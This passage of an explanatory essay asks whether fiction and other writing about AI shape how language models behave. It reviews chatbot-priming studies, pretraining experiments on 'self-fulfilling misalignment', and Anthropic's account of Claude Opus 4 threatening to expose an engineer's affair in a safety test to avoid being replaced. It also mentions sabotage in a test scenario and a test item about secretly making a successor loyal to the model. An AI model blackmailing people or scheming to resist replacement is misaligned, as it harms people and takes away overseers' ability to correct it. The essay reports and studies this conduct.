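In 2026 his team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about the future they would prefer. The United States and China make a mutually verifiable deal to ban runaway improvement by AI systems, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work. Vicsek and Pintér would recognise this as an attempt to close the imagination gap, since it gives officials a detailed good outcome to argue for. But it does not remove Vance's objection, because an official who believes that China would cheat can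 enjoy *Plan A* and still prefer to race. He cannot learn from either story whether he is right about China.

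## Whether stories about AI change how AI systems behave

Critics of *AI 2027* fear that it will speed up the race it describes. Stories about hostile machines might also help make real machines hostile, in two ways. People who have learned from films to distrust AI may talk to a chatbot in ways that bring out unpleasant answers. Companies also train language models on huge collections of text, which include many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

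### What people expect of a chatbot

In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot that offered mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and the third that it would try to deceive them. They warned the third group that it would act nice only to sell a service, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*.

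The descriptions were unrelated to the software. Half of each group talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

Most people believed the hopeful description of the chatbot (88 per cent) or the neutral one (79 per cent), but only 44 per cent believed the warning. People who had heard that the chatbot cared rated its advice more highly. Conversations also grew warmer over time if users thought the chatbot was caring, and colder if they thought it was malicious.

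A language model writes its reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so the user's tone affects the answer. Someone who opens with "Thanks for listening, I've had an awful week" will probably get a warmer reply than someone who opens with "What are you trying to sell me?" If the second person finds the reply cold, their next message may be even sharper. A system that follows fixed rules leaves less room for this spiral. According to the MIT Media Lab abstract for *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, the effects of priming were stronger for the more sophisticated model, while Scientific American reports that the rule-based ELIZA showed no such effect.

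The experiment is good evidence that a short description changes how people judge a chatbot, but much weaker evidence that fear makes a chatbot dangerous. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* concludes that people who expect manipulation start a hostile loop, "so that the bot acts as expected". But the researchers measured the tone of the conversations, and a chatbot that replies curtly to a curt user isn't necessarily manipulating them. Some of the comparisons also depend on what people came to believe rather than what the researchers had told them, and the minority who believed the warning may have been more suspicious to begin with.

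The participants also didn't watch any films. Pataranutaporn thinks people get their ideas of AI from works like *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*, and he traces his own friendlier view to *Doraemon*, a cartoon about a robot cat that he watched as a child. That is plausible, but a film someone saw ten years ago probably affects their conversation with a chatbot less than a warning about that chatbot a minute beforehand.

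Other experiments have mostly measured people's responses rather than the AI's behavior. Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed 470 people either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models could have intentions or remember things, and a second study with 604 people found the same.

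Frightening descriptions may have less effect. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023) reports that people performed better when working with a sham AI system, even after the researchers had described it negatively. The researchers concluded that their description mattered less than the high expectations people already had of AI. This counts against the idea that films have taught everyone to expect the worst.

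### Rebellious machines in the training text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*. In *post-training*, they teach it to answer as a helpful assistant. In situations that post-training did not cover, the model may fall back on patterns from the pretraining text. If AIs facing shutdown usually fight back in that text, then fighting back is a likely continuation when the model itself plays an AI facing shutdown. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

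Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a fairly small language model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

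The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. An AI system had written the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question based on that story, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values.

The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from *AI 2027*, essays, blogs and podcasts. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer to these questions. It includes two extra versions of the model that were trained on the invented documents only during a short final stage, just before post-training.

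| Text about AI in training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra bad behaviour throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra bad behaviour at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Extra good behaviour throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Extra good behaviour at the end | 1% | 15% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, and much of it remained after post-training. The effect also extended to the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook and had no matching documents. On these, the rate before post-training fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent.

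The evidence on examples of misaligned AI is mixed. Spreading them throughout training raised the rate by only six points, to about what a model would score by guessing, and did not raise it at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained this way did better than the one that had learned from ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, but they have no firm explanation. Examples added at the end of training did have a lasting effect, but half of the training text in that final stage was about misaligned AI, far more than in any ordinary collection of text.

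The researchers had the resources to train each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well through a long task with access to email and other tools, which these models were too weak to attempt. When the researchers trained the four main versions further on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had learned from examples of well-behaved AIs.

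### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

The AI company Anthropic has publicly blamed text about AI for the behaviour of its model Claude Opus 4. In a 2025 safety test, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reports that the testers had left it only two real options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

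A year later, Anthropic wrote on X that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) quotes this statement but describes the cause as "fictional stories", which the statement does not mention. However, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction.

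They think the immediate cause was a gap in post-training. Almost all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, so it had little preparation for a test in which it could act on its own. They propose that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits their explanation, since post-training had tied good behaviour to the name Claude.

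Researchers also tried to change models' expectations by training them on new stories, written by AI systems, about AIs that follow the principles Anthropic has set out for Claude. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these stories and other documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

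These results show that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail, since the stories could have helped whatever the cause. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove science fiction from the training text and run the test again.

AI systems may also learn good behaviour more from reasons than from fiction. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated misbehaviour in their tests by training on a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. The stories also include the characters' reasons for acting as they do, and the researchers don't know which features of the stories matter.

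According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, warned in 2025 that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text appears to portray such AIs much more negatively. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments with small models cannot test it.

### Novels, essays and safety research

Text about dangerous AI includes newspaper articles, philosophers' essays and technical papers as well as novels. Evidence that this "AI discourse" as a whole affects AI systems therefore does not show that the fiction in it does.

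The model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered text chose fewer misaligned answers, but nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing fictional villains, because the filter also removed many other documents. It removed every document that named one of 32 fictional villains, such as HAL 9000 and Skynet. It also removed documents that named AI companies or safety organisations, used any of 151 general terms such as "large language models", or combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". The removed documents included a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

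Their invented documents have the same limitation, because they included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film summaries, and the researchers did not test each kind separately. Removing novels and film scripts from the training data would not remove their plots, because reviews, jokes and essays retell them, so a model can learn what HAL did without reading Arthur C. Clarke.

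In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested stories on their own, but only hopeful ones. One set contained 5,219 works based on out-of-copyright fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the models' answers much less than the documents about specific dilemmas did. The researchers suggest that most of a novel's text is about scenery and other characters, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story like *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own successor. The dilemma documents also resembled the test questions much more closely, which may explain most of the difference.

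Directly testing the effect of dystopian fiction would require two more models. One would be trained on text that includes all the essays and research but no fiction about hostile AI, and the other on text that includes the fiction but not the essays and research. Until somebody trains such a pair, the claim that dystopian novels make AI systems misbehave remains a plausible guess.

### Writing about machines that behave well

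Some people, including Pataranutaporn, want more hopeful science fiction about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has run a competition to imagine worlds with friendly AI and helped to set up another for television scripts. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its work on the future, told Scientific American that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The winning script in the first television contest was about a murder that shakes a town where AI serves everyone equally.

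Such stories might help people close the imagination gap, but a contest is a poor way to change language models. The extra documents in Tice and colleagues' main experiment totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 long novels. Anthropic found a benefit from as little as 14 million tokens of stories, or about a hundred novels, but its researchers chose when the model would learn from them. A novelist who publishes one hopeful book can't control when a model learns from it, and a company that wants thousands of stories can generate them itself.

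The best time in training to add good examples is uncertain. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them late. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the training documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while models trained on them only near the end did not improve. The reflections were not fiction, so developers can evidently shape a model's values early without stories.

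These findings don't give novelists a reason to stop writing dystopias. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing text about AI, and once a model had those examples, removing the other text made little difference after post-training. Many of the examples describe an AI that considers a harmful option before rejecting it.

A hopeful story that improved a model's behaviour could also make its users less careful. People who were told that Pataranutaporn's chatbot cared about them rated its advice more highly than others who used the same program, and the researchers warned that such descriptions could lead users to trust bad advice.

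The stories may also address only one kind of dystopia. In Tice and colleagues' test, the good answer is usually to defer to the developers or report a problem to human overseers. That is the right lesson for a machine that might rebel, but in other dystopias the machine does harm by obeying. Orwell's telescreen never disobeys the Party, and the AI in *Warden* is dangerous to the tenants because it serves the landlord so well.
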